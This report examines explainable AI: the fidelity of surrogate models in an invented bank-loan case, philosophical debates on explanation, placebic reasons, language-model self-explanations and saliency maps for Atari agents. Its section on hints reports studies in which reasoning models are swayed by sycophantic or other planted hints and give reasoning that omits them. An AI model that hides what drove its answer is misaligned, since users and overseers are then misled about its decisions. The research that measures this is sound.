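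A sum of weights can't show that two words matter only in combination. Suppose a program returns 0.9 when "Posting" and "Host" both appear and 0 otherwise. If LIME counted every copy equally, its best fit would give each word a weight of 0.3. The explanation would imply that the message without "Host" still gets 0.3, when it gets 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful explanation of this form may exist when a model is very uneven even near the case being explained, and they suggest telling the user how well the sum fits. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) also warns that the same data and model can yield different explanations, and random copies are an obvious way for that to happen from one run to the next.

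### Ninety-five per cent fidelity at the bank

A simple model with a high fidelity score can still be of little use to the people who need an explanation. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a loan and the bank's network refuses 200. The bank fits a decision tree with one question, whether the applicant has any savings. The tree's answer differs from the network's in 50 cases, all among the refused applicants, so its fidelity is 95% overall but only 75% for the people who were refused.

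| | Tree lends | Tree refuses | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network lends (800) | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| Network refuses (200) | 50 | 150 | 75% |
| All applicants (1,000) | 850 | 150 | 95% |

The bank can truthfully advertise that its simple model has 95 per cent fidelity to the complex one. But people rarely ask why they got a loan, and among the refused applicants, who will ask, fidelity is 75 per cent. A decision tree that approved everybody would have 80 per cent fidelity overall without explaining any refusals.

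For 50 refused applicants, the tree provides no reason for the refusal because it predicts approval. The bank can identify these people because it has both outputs for every application, so it could tell them that its summary doesn't cover their case.

The other 150 are in a worse position, although the tree and the network agree about every one of them. Suppose the network ignores savings and refuses anyone who has used more than 80 per cent of their card limit. If everyone without savings is also above that threshold, the tree can match those refusals by checking savings instead. All 150 are then told that the bank refused them because they had no savings, which is as misleading as the explanation in the earlier loan example.

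Checking more past applications like these would not expose the mistake, because in all of them a lack of savings goes with a full credit card. To expose it, the bank has to alter an application. If it adds €5,000 of savings to a refused application, leaves the card balance alone and runs both programs again, only the tree's answer changes. LIME routinely makes such alterations, so it would give savings a weight close to zero, provided its altered copies vary savings independently of the card balance.

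Balagopalan and colleagues found with real data that average fidelity can hide large differences between groups. They fitted surrogates to neural networks and to simpler statistical models on four standard datasets, and compared fidelity by sex or race, though not between refused and accepted applicants. The largest gaps were in data on whether law students pass the bar exam. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average with LIME, and 13.5 points below with a surrogate for the whole network. In data about reoffending, the gaps were at most about one point. The worst-served group wasn't always the smallest. Rebalancing the training data narrowed the gaps in some cases but didn't remove them.

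They also proved that such gaps can mislead anyone who uses a surrogate to check whether a model is fair. Suppose half the bank's applicants are women, and the network refuses 125 women and 75 men, so it lends to 75 per cent of women and 85 per cent of men. If the tree's 50 errors are all women whom the network refused, the tree refuses 75 women and 75 men and lends to 85 per cent of both. An inspector who looked only at the tree would find no difference between the sexes.

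### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants courts, hospitals and lenders to replace opaque models explained by surrogates with models that people can read. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because if a surrogate matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people who rely on it. Since people can't tell whether they are in that tenth, she thinks they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

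Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, reports a similar argument by the philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz, the *factivity dilemma*. An explanation has to be true, as Hempel required, but modern networks are so complicated that people can grasp them only in simplified form. Any account of a network that people can use is therefore partly false, and an accurate one is too complicated for them to use. Taken strictly, the dilemma means that an explanation can contain no falsehood.

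Both arguments assume that an explanation has to reproduce the whole model. The bank could instead tell an applicant, "With a card balance of €2,250 or less, we would have lent you the money." This leaves out nearly everything about the network but may still be strictly true of it. Rudin separately objects that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense. Her example is a pair of heat maps that mark the parts of an image that a classifier uses. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

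Rudin's strongest point is that a simple model fitted to a complex one, called a surrogate, can match its predictions for different reasons. This applies directly to the savings tree. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin answers that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a program that doesn't use it. COMPAS may be such a program, but she can't confirm this because it is secret. She proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

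For high-stakes decisions, then, Rudin accepts no error about how the model works. At present, the defendant or patient suffers the consequences of such errors. Her alternative would shift the burden to the developers, who would have to build a readable model and might lose the income from a secret one. She thinks the loss in accuracy would usually be small. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information, and in her own project on New York's power grid the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Those examples use tables of meaningful facts, though. She concedes that deep networks have a large advantage with images, and that "readable" is much harder to define there.

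### Páez on understanding without explanation

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accepts that surrogates aren't explanations but still defends them. He keeps the traditional view that an explanation must be true, and argues that opaque models can't meet this condition because nobody can trace a particular decision to particular causes among millions of interdependent values. But he thinks people can understand things without explanations. A mechanical model of the planets can show somebody why Mars seems to move backwards, even if she can't put the reason into words. A subway map helps passengers find their way because it distorts distances and the positions of tunnels.

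Páez takes the central idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". In the passage he quotes, a model can be "true enough" because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth in irrelevant respects, or because it fails only in cases we don't care about. It can also be true enough for one purpose and not for another. The savings tree is an example. For a branch manager who wants to know roughly how many loans to prepare for, the tree's answer of 850 instead of 800 may be close enough. A refused applicant gets nothing from the tree or gets the wrong reason, because its failures are all in the cases she cares about.

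*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) relaxes the truth requirement in another way, borrowed from van Fraassen's philosophy of science. An account of an opaque model must be useful in practice and empirically adequate, meaning that it fits what we can observe, but it needn't be literally true. Whether an account is adequate depends on which observations count. The savings tree fits 95 per cent of the applications in the bank's records, but it doesn't fit what would happen if the refused applicants reapplied with savings, which is equally observable.

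Páez argues that a person can also understand why something happened while relying on some falsehoods. An engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge uses Newton's physics, which is false, and may still understand why the bridge fell. This seems right, but the engineer's falsehood is in the background theory, and what she says about the bridge itself (that a bolt sheared, for instance) is true. The savings tree is closer to an example from Duncan Pritchard that Páez tries to overcome. A man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, doesn't understand why it burned down. The 150 applicants are likewise wrong about the particular cause.

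Páez requires a surrogate to fit the original model closely enough, to come with enough information about its limits, and to be understandable to its intended users. He insists on complete openness about the limits. The tolerable error is therefore whatever the developer can't remove by improving the fit, provided she discloses it. The user still bears that error, because a refused applicant who is warned that the surrogate fails for one in four such applicants can't tell whether it fails for her.

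He also prefers surrogates for a whole model to methods like LIME. He thinks somebody who changes the inputs and watches the outputs learns only which inputs go with which outputs, and ends up trusting the machine like an oracle. The loan case suggests the opposite ranking. The tree gives a false overall picture, whereas altering one application is enough to show that savings don't matter.

Páez's dispute with Besold and Uckelman is partly about words. They apply "explanation" even to accounts that are not strictly true, while he requires strict truth for "explanation" but not for "understanding". He argues that "explanation" loses its meaning if it covers anything that makes a model easier to understand. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, note that Hempel called an account with every feature of an explanation except truth a "potential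 explanation". They add that without some formal link between a surrogate and the original, such as a guaranteed similarity, there is no ground for saying that an account of one applies to the other. The reply about savings is a potential explanation of the refusal, and the fidelity score does not make it an actual one.

### Idealisation and deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin from the history of science. Scientists have never required their models to be strictly true, and those models are full of idealisations, or intentional distortions. A physics teacher who ignores air resistance isn't deceiving her class. So knowing that a surrogate distorts the model doesn't settle whether the surrogate is any good. Sullivan proposes a framework for deciding whether a method's distortions can be part of a successful idealisation or are deceptive, as its critics claim. With it, she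 finds that leading methods of both main kinds, those that rank the importance of inputs and those that state what change would have reversed the decision, are subject to idealisation failure, and she suggests remedies.

The teacher's simplification is "intentional" because she chose to ignore air resistance and knows that her equations will fail for a feather. Nobody at the bank chose to replace card use with savings. The fitting procedure did it because the two went together in the data, and the bank may never find out. This can deceive an applicant even though nobody set out to deceive her. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) allows for such cases, since it traces deceptive explanations to technical limits, human biases and the priorities of organisations as well as to malice. On Sullivan's approach, the tolerable errors are those that a method's purpose can justify. A scientist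 who idealises usually bears the consequences herself when her prediction fails, but the bank's errors affect an applicant who didn't choose the simplification and doesn't know about it.

Oh defends surrogates and similar methods on the ground that science needs only *bounded factivity*, or truth within limits that the researcher states. The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues. They trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used explanation methods to see what the networks relied on. The best network relied more on nerve tissue and two less studied kinds of cell than on the insulin-producing cells that most research focuses on. The methods also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue themselves and found, after allowing for age, sex and weight, that fat cells lay closer to the hormone-producing clusters in people with diabetes.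 The explanation gave them something to test, and they would have lost some time if it had been wrong.

A refused applicant can't run a study of her own refusal. Oh limits the defence to models that researchers use for discovery and can open freely, and sets aside proprietary systems, so it isn't meant to cover her. One of Oh's more general replies to Rudin is that a readable model also simplifies the world, so anyone who accepts imperfect fidelity there should accept it between a surrogate and a network. But the two imperfections affect the applicant differently. A readable scoring rule may be quite wrong about who repays loans and still give the correct reason for her refusal, because that rule determined the decision. A surrogate adds a second possible error, because it can misstate the reason for the network's decision.

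Even for science, Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, have since narrowed the defence. They describe a chain,

f ← h ← g,

in which the model h approximates the phenomenon f and the explanation g approximates the model. Researchers check the first link by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and the second by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check shows that the model works *in the way the phenomenon works*, and better scores on both wouldn't show it either. If the bank's network predicted every default and a tree matched the network perfectly, it still wouldn't follow that whatever the tree asks about makes people default. The chain can suggest a hypothesis, but only other evidence can support it.

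### Checking one method against another

Nobody has the correct explanation of a network to hand, so there is nothing to mark a surrogate against. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose to look for consistency instead. Their criterion of *explanatory robustness* applies to different methods that aim to explain the same thing. If X(z) and X̂(z) are the explanations that two methods give of a decision z, it requires

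d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε,

where φ translates one method's output into the form of the other, d measures how far apart they are, and ε is the tolerance. The methods must also give different explanations of clearly different decisions, since otherwise their agreement would mean little.

Schuster and Boge require something similar of each method taken alone, and call it *explanation method robustness*. Similar cases should get similar explanations,

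if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ,

and clearly different cases should get different ones. Popular methods often fail these tests. Schuster and Boge cite work in which LIME and SHAP, another widely used method for ranking inputs, rarely agreed. In another study, most of the heat maps for trained image networks looked strikingly like those for untrained networks with random settings.

Schuster and Boge present their criteria as necessary for trust and say that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. In the bank's case, a second tree fitted to the same 1,000 decisions might well use savings too, and both trees would then give the same wrong reason. LIME goes wrong in different ways, so it would probably disagree with both trees when applied to one of the refusals, which makes it a much better check. Schuster and Boge leave every tolerance for error to the context, and their formulas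 contain no term for the user. In practice, whoever runs the test will set ε, although the result affects the applicant.

### How much error is too much

None of these writers gives a threshold that a bank could use. Rudin says that 90 per cent agreement is not enough but doesn't say what figure would be. Páez asks for "the right fit". Oh admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet, and asks what would count as sufficient bounds. Leue and colleagues' demand for "provably correct" information doesn't provide a threshold either, because a statement can be provable from the tree but false of the network.

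A percentage would be the wrong kind of threshold anyway, because fidelity describes a method over many cases, whereas Besold and Uckelman's conditions apply to one output for one user. The reply about savings gives the applicant the wrong reason, and would do so even if the method's fidelity were 99 per cent rather than 95.

Elgin's idea of irrelevant departures from the truth gives a better reading of truth sufficiency, in which a reply is true enough if the user loses nothing by relying on its false parts. The applicant in the earlier loan example earned €2,100 a month, and the bank's formula gave full marks for any income of €2,000 or more, so a letter that puts her income at €2,000 is false but true enough. The reply about a missed payment in March was not true enough, because the bank refused her the loan because of that false entry.

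Accuracy sufficiency, which concerns what the reply says about the program, works the same way. With her record as it stood, she needed a card balance of €2,250 or less to get the loan. If the bank rounds this down to €2,200 and she pays her balance down to that, she scores 60.7 and gets the loan. If it rounds up to €2,300 and she pays down to that, she scores 59.3 and doesn't get it. Both replies are off by €50, but only the first is accurate enough for her.

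The savings tree's reply, like "You have no savings" earlier, is true of the 150 applicants but not accurate about the program. A tree based on card use instead could meet all four conditions. So a surrogate can produce an explanation in Besold and Uckelman's sense, but its fidelity score doesn't show whether it has.

The bank can test each letter's advice before sending the letter. It makes the recommended change in a copy of the applicant's file, runs the network again and checks whether the answer is now yes. This tests the part of the reply she will act on, whether it came from a tree, LIME or a clerk's guess. The test requires inputs that a person can name and change one at a time, such as a card balance, rather than the pixels of a camera image.

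## Language models that explain their own answers

A bank can ask a large language model for the advice in a letter before testing it. If someone asks a chatbot why it recommended refusing a loan, it returns a fluent paragraph of reasons, which researchers call a *self-explanation*. It does this for right and wrong answers alike, so almost everyone who asks gets a reason. Self-explanations are therefore a good test of epistemic satisfaction, the user's impression that she has found the explanation she was looking for. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how little a reason has to contain for people to accept it.

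### Reasons with nothing in them

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, ran their best-known experiment at a university photocopier in New York. When somebody was about to put money in the machine, an experimenter asked to go first. Each of 120 people heard one of three versions of the request. One version gave the reason "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, since people rarely use a photocopier for anything else. The researchers called this *placebic* information, after the placebo, a pill with no drug in it. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

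| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| "May I use the xerox machine?" | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| The same, "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| The same, "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script, roughly "if a favour comes with a reason, comply", until the favour is big enough to make them listen to the reason.

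Popular accounts tend to leave out the results for large favours. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), also doubts the result for small favours. Across small and large favours combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed to the bare request and 50 per cent to the one with the empty reason, a difference of 12.5 percentage points with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 11. For small favours alone, the difference is 33 points with a standard error of 14, but it amounts to only five people, and a small study that allows many comparisons often produces one that looks significant.

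Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) describes a partial replication at copying machines that did not get the same result. People were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, which suggests they were listening to the reason. The original researchers replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Irrational Labs, a consultancy, describes a later trial in which teenagers received text messages reminding them to wear a motion sensor. Adding "because your participation is precious" made no reliable difference.

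People may also give way at a photocopier out of politeness, without feeling that they have received an explanation. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in software and asked people how they felt. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. In the empty version, the app requested the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". In the real version, it displayed an explanation that the algorithm would use them to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs.

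Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who read empty explanations and all ten who read real ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six with real ones, though four of those six agreed strongly. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody without explanations chose it, but four people with empty explanations did. They had read only that the recommendation was best because the algorithm had calculated it.

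Because the groups were this small, Eiband and colleagues didn't test the numbers for significance. Other experiments point the other way. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation never raised people's reported trust, and lowered it for a classifier that was right 97 per cent of the time. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that fewer people followed an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won when the guesses came with plausible but unfaithful reasons.

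So people don't accept just any reason, but they may still be poor at telling a useful explanation from an empty one that is equally well phrased. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, measured satisfaction and performance separately. Their 189 participants had to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. The best age depends on things like lifespan and marital status. Everybody practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. A third also read useful explanations, a third read empty ones, and a third read none. Then everybody did ten new cases without help.

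The participants rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying. On the new cases, however, people who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than people who had read empty ones (p = 0.0025). They also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than people with no explanation (p = 0.036), but their errors were not significantly smaller than that group's (p = 0.073).

### How a model produces its reasons

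Researchers wrote the explanations in the pension experiment by hand, so they knew which ones were empty. Nobody knows in advance which of a language model's explanations are empty, because of how the model produces them. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The reasons can come before the answer or after it. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning they come before. If q is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer, the model produces r and a with probability

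P(r, a | q) = P(r | q) × P(a | q, r).

Developers of *reasoning models* train them to write a good deal of r before they answer. If the model answers at once and the user then asks "why?", it produces an explanation e after the answer:

P(a, e | q) = P(a | q) × P(e | q, a).

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. When the model reasons first, it computes the answer from the question and the reasoning together, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the question also affects the answer directly, so a phrase in the question can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The phrase can also lead the model to argue for a particular answer without mentioning the phrase.

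MYCIN's trace was a record of its computation, because the program printed the rule it had run. A language model picks the words of its explanation in the same way as the words of its answer. The answer results from billions of multiplications and additions, and the explanation is not a record of these because nothing in the procedure describes them in words.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to doubt that self-explanations are faithful, citing Sarkar's argument that a model has no access to the process that generates its outputs. That argument may be slightly too strong, because most language models carry forward some of the internal values they computed for earlier tokens, and an answer to "why?" could in principle draw on them. But developers optimise models for coherent and helpful text, which rewards a convincing reason whether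 or not it is the real one. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, in which case the model explains a decision it would not otherwise have made.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and simple, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Chacón Sartori suggests that language models may be good at producing lovely explanations that are not likely, and tested them on two engineering tasks. When the models tried to make compiled programs run better, they could observe little of what determined the result, and their changes succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When they chose settings for training a machine-learning model, they could observe much more, and their explanations were right more often than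 their changes succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't have told from the text alone whether to trust the explanation, the change or neither. The experiments tested whether the explanations were true of the task, not whether they accurately described the language model itself, and two tasks are too few to show how general the pattern is.

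### Hints that go unmentioned

To test whether an explanation is accurate about the model itself, researchers need to know something that influenced the model's answer, so they can plant an influence themselves. Suppose a bank clerk pastes an application into a chatbot, asks whether to lend, and gets a yes. She starts a new conversation, pastes in the same application and adds, "My manager thinks we should refuse this one." Now the chatbot recommends refusal, citing the applicant's high card balance. The balance was just as high the first time. The sentence about the manager changed the recommendation, but the chatbot's reasoning doesn't mention it.

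Miles Turpin and colleagues published a test of this kind in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models tended to choose (A) on new questions and gave arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in questions to reasoning models and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

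*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a larger test on newer reasoning models. Its faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers for which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by another language model, Claude Sonnet.

| Type of hint | Cases in which it influenced the answer | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
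| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rate across all 10,276 cases is about 70 per cent, but individual models acknowledged some hints far less often. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged the consistency hint in 13.9 per cent of cases, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the sycophancy hint in 24.2 per cent.

The reasoning most often omitted the two kinds of hint that apply social pressure, consistency and sycophancy, and most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule. The researchers had instead expected it to omit subtle hints, such as those in metadata, more often than obvious ones. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with whoever is asking, so the clerk's sentence about her manager is roughly this kind of hint. The pattern is unfortunate for ordinary users, whose questions are much more likely to contain an opinion than a stolen answer.

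These rates should be interpreted with caution, because reasoning that omits a hint may otherwise be accurate. The card balance may well have counted against the applicant too. Answers can also change between runs of the same prompt, or when a single comma is removed, so Herrewijnen and colleagues want tests of faithfulness to allow for both effects. The rates also depend on the method of judging. A simple keyword search would give a rate of zero for hints that consist of a visual pattern, because it would have no words to look for, and *Lie to Me* leaves these hints out of the comparison.

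The chatbot's reasoning about the card balance fails two of the four conditions. It fails accuracy sufficiency because it omits what made the difference between yes and no, and it fails communicative effectiveness because the clerk can't learn from it to leave her manager out of the question next time. It meets truth sufficiency, since the balance is high, and the clerk will probably find it satisfying.

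### Asking what would have changed the answer

A user can also ask the model for a *counterfactual* explanation, which describes a change to the case that would have led to a different answer. For example, a model that has predicted a high risk of heart disease might add that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. The user can test this claim by entering the altered case in a new conversation and checking whether the model predicts a low risk.

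Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this systematically with seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They used small datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease that contained every combination of a few features. The income dataset had 1,920 combinations, and a model had to predict from a person's age and education whether she earned more than $50,000 a year. Because the researchers collected the model's prediction for every combination, they knew exactly where its answer changed.

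They call a counterfactual *valid* if it really changes the model's answer, and *minimal* if no smaller change would do so. If z is the original case, z′ the model's counterfactual and z* the nearest case with the other answer, the excess distance is

ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*),

where d runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is the greatest distance between any two cases in the data.

Without further instructions, an average of 97.14 per cent of the models' counterfactuals for the income data were valid, but they were far from minimal. OpenAI's o3's counterfactuals were all valid, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for incomes and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to alter a house so that its price would exceed $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its counterfactuals were the largest house in the data, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

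When Mayne and colleagues told the models to make the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little to alter their predictions. Validity for the income data fell to 36.30 per cent. Across all the models and data, only 14.9 per cent of the counterfactuals were exactly minimal. The researchers also tested whether Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were too unstable for anyone to say where they changed. They reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91.4 per cent of the model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording.

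Both faults would matter to the loan applicant who owes €2,700 on her card and needs to reduce the debt to €2,250. "If you owed nothing on your card, we would have lent you the money" is valid, but she would repay €2,700 if she followed it, when €450 is enough. If she were told "If you owed €2,500" instead, she would repay less, but her score would reach only 56.7 and the bank would refuse her again.

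A more recent study is more encouraging about larger models. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models judged whether film reviews were positive and how pairs of sentences were logically related. Each model classified a text, edited it to reverse its own classification and then classified the edited text. The researchers measured faithfulness as the flip rate,

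(1/N) × Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)],

which is the share of the N texts for which the model f gave the edited version x′ᵢ a different label from the original xᵢ.

The flip rate rose with model size (a correlation of 0.87), by about 12 percentage points for each doubling of the number of parameters. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the right label.

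Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals. Differences between the studies may explain this. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, so their study leaves out the very small models, which may account for much of the trend that Kalyvas and colleagues found. The two studies also measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues show that larger models are better at reversing their own answers, but they couldn't measure how far an edit goes beyond the point where the answer changes, because nobody can list every possible film review. Replacing "terrible" with "great" is a small edit, but it may take a review far beyond that point. The loan applicant needs to know where the answer changes, and size may help less with that. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier,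 so current ones may do better.

Kalyvas and colleagues also prompted the models to identify the main reason for a classification first and then edit that part of the text. The edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked as evidence, but they reversed the model's answer less often. The explanations therefore looked more sensible to a human reader but were less informative about the model.

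### What "why did you say that?" asks for

It seems that a self-explanation can still be an explanation even though it isn't a readout and often leaves out what mattered. Like the clerk who gave the applicant the right reply by luck, a language model can meet Besold and Uckelman's conditions without any insight into its own workings. But because the text isn't a readout, somebody has to check whether it is accurate instead of assuming that it is.

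Herrewijnen and colleagues consider self-explanations highly plausible but doubt that they are faithful. They think self-explanations may still be highly *actionable*, meaning that they help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. Actionability is close to communicative effectiveness. For instance, a model could put the output of a more faithful but technical method into plain words. It could also set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, or present different viewpoints for people to discuss.

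They also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability can't replace faithfulness. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments whose value doesn't lie in showing how the model reached its conclusion. The two claims are consistent only if the need for faithfulness depends on what the user is relying on. A doctor who reads that a patient's blood test supports a diagnosis can look up the test, so it doesn't matter to her whether the test influenced the model. The loan applicant relies on a claim about the program itself, so if that claim is unfaithful she may pay off the wrong debt.

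The same point applies to the view that "why did you say that?" asks for a justification, as it usually does between colleagues. Someone who asks a doctor why she suspects meningitis wants her grounds for suspecting it, not an account of what happened in her brain. If a user asks a chatbot the question in this sense, a self-explanation can be a good reply, provided the grounds it gives are true and support the answer, even if it doesn't mention a hint.

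But it should make the user more careful. The clerk's chatbot could argue for lending or for refusing, depending on a sentence about her manager, so the fact that it argued for refusal is poor evidence that refusal is right. She has to judge the argument herself, which people find hard. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. They also point out that technical language may convince a layperson when a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. A justification is therefore most useful to someone who knows the subject almost well enough to have written it. A developer misleads the user by presenting a justification as an account of how the system decided.

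### Whether satisfaction should be a condition

None of the experiments with empty reasons refutes Besold and Uckelman, since the reason "because they are necessary for the algorithm" still fails their criterion of communicative effectiveness, however much people like it.

The better argument against making satisfaction necessary is that some users, like the suspicious loan applicant, keep searching after an accurate reply. Suppose the chatbot tells the clerk, "I recommended refusal because you mentioned that your manager wanted one. Without that sentence I would have recommended lending." This is accurate, and she can act on it by asking again without the sentence. But she may not believe that one remark could reverse a decision about a loan, and go on looking for something in the applicant's finances. If satisfaction were necessary, her disbelief would keep the accurate reply from counting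 as an explanation, even though the misleading paragraph about the card balance would have satisfied her easily.

Should we then treat satisfaction as a warning sign? That would make sense only if empty explanations satisfied people *more* often than useful ones. Bayes' theorem shows why:

P(useful | satisfied) / P(empty | satisfied) = [P(useful) / P(empty)] × [P(satisfied | useful) / P(satisfied | empty)].

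Satisfaction counts against an explanation only if the last fraction is below 1. In the pension experiment, people rated both kinds as equally satisfying, which suggests a fraction of about 1. A user's satisfaction was therefore almost no evidence of which kind she had read. The fraction may be higher where the explanations are plainly senseless, as some were in the image-classifier experiment. It could fall below 1 if developers chose prompts or trained models to produce the explanations people liked best, since the prompt that made counterfactuals look more human also made them less faithful.

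Developers should treat satisfaction as a separate goal and measure it apart from the other three conditions. A high score should not make up for failing one of them. Satisfaction is still worth pursuing, because if an applicant is still puzzled, the bank may not have answered her question, and it can learn this from her complaint. As a simple precaution, Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing a new explanation with an empty one as well as with none. If users like it no better than the empty one, their approval has little to do with its content.

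## Game-playing agents that act on screen pixels

A program that plays a video game from screen pixels outputs only joystick moves. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't give reasons in words its user already knows, so its developers need some other way to explain the moves.

Besold and Uckelman don't discuss programs that act on sensory data. This section applies their four conditions to one such program, and the verdicts are the report author's own. The closest published argument comes from research on social robots. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke (2021) argue that people can make sense of a robot only if they can reliably judge what its sensors lead it to know or believe about its surroundings. Most people who deal with robots don't understand those sensors well, and Thellman and Ziemke consider this a difficult problem that is unique to social robotics.

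In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) suggest that people have less trouble understanding each other because they share a type of body, background knowledge and a context. In their example, a man asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. He has to ask what it is doing before he can ask why. Sakai and Nagai also doubt that showing the basis of a machine's judgement is enough. They think this helps experts debug a system, but convinces other people only when they would have judged the same way.

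A video game should be an easier case than a robot, because the user sees the same screen as the program.

### From pixels to moves

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, such as points in a game. For *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained agents to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. In Pong, for example, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball.

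The agent's neural network receives each frame as an 80-by-80 grid of grey values, or 6,400 numbers. Four layers of filters reduce these to 800, and a memory layer with 256 units combines them with information from earlier frames. The network then outputs a score for each possible move and an estimate of future reward. The agent is more likely to make moves with higher scores.

Over 40 million frames, the training procedure adjusted the network to increase the total reward,

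r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₖ is the reward k steps ahead and γ, here 0.99, gives later rewards less weight. A point 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Nothing in this procedure refers to a ball or a paddle. The filters come to respond to whatever patterns of grey help to raise the total, and nobody chooses those patterns or names them.

### Blurring the screen piece by piece

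To find out which parts of the screen affect the agent's choice, Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region and measure how much the scores change. The altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask whose value is highest at the chosen pixel and falls towards 0 around it. If zₐ is the score of move a for the original frame and z′ₐ its score for the altered one, the *saliency* of that pixel is

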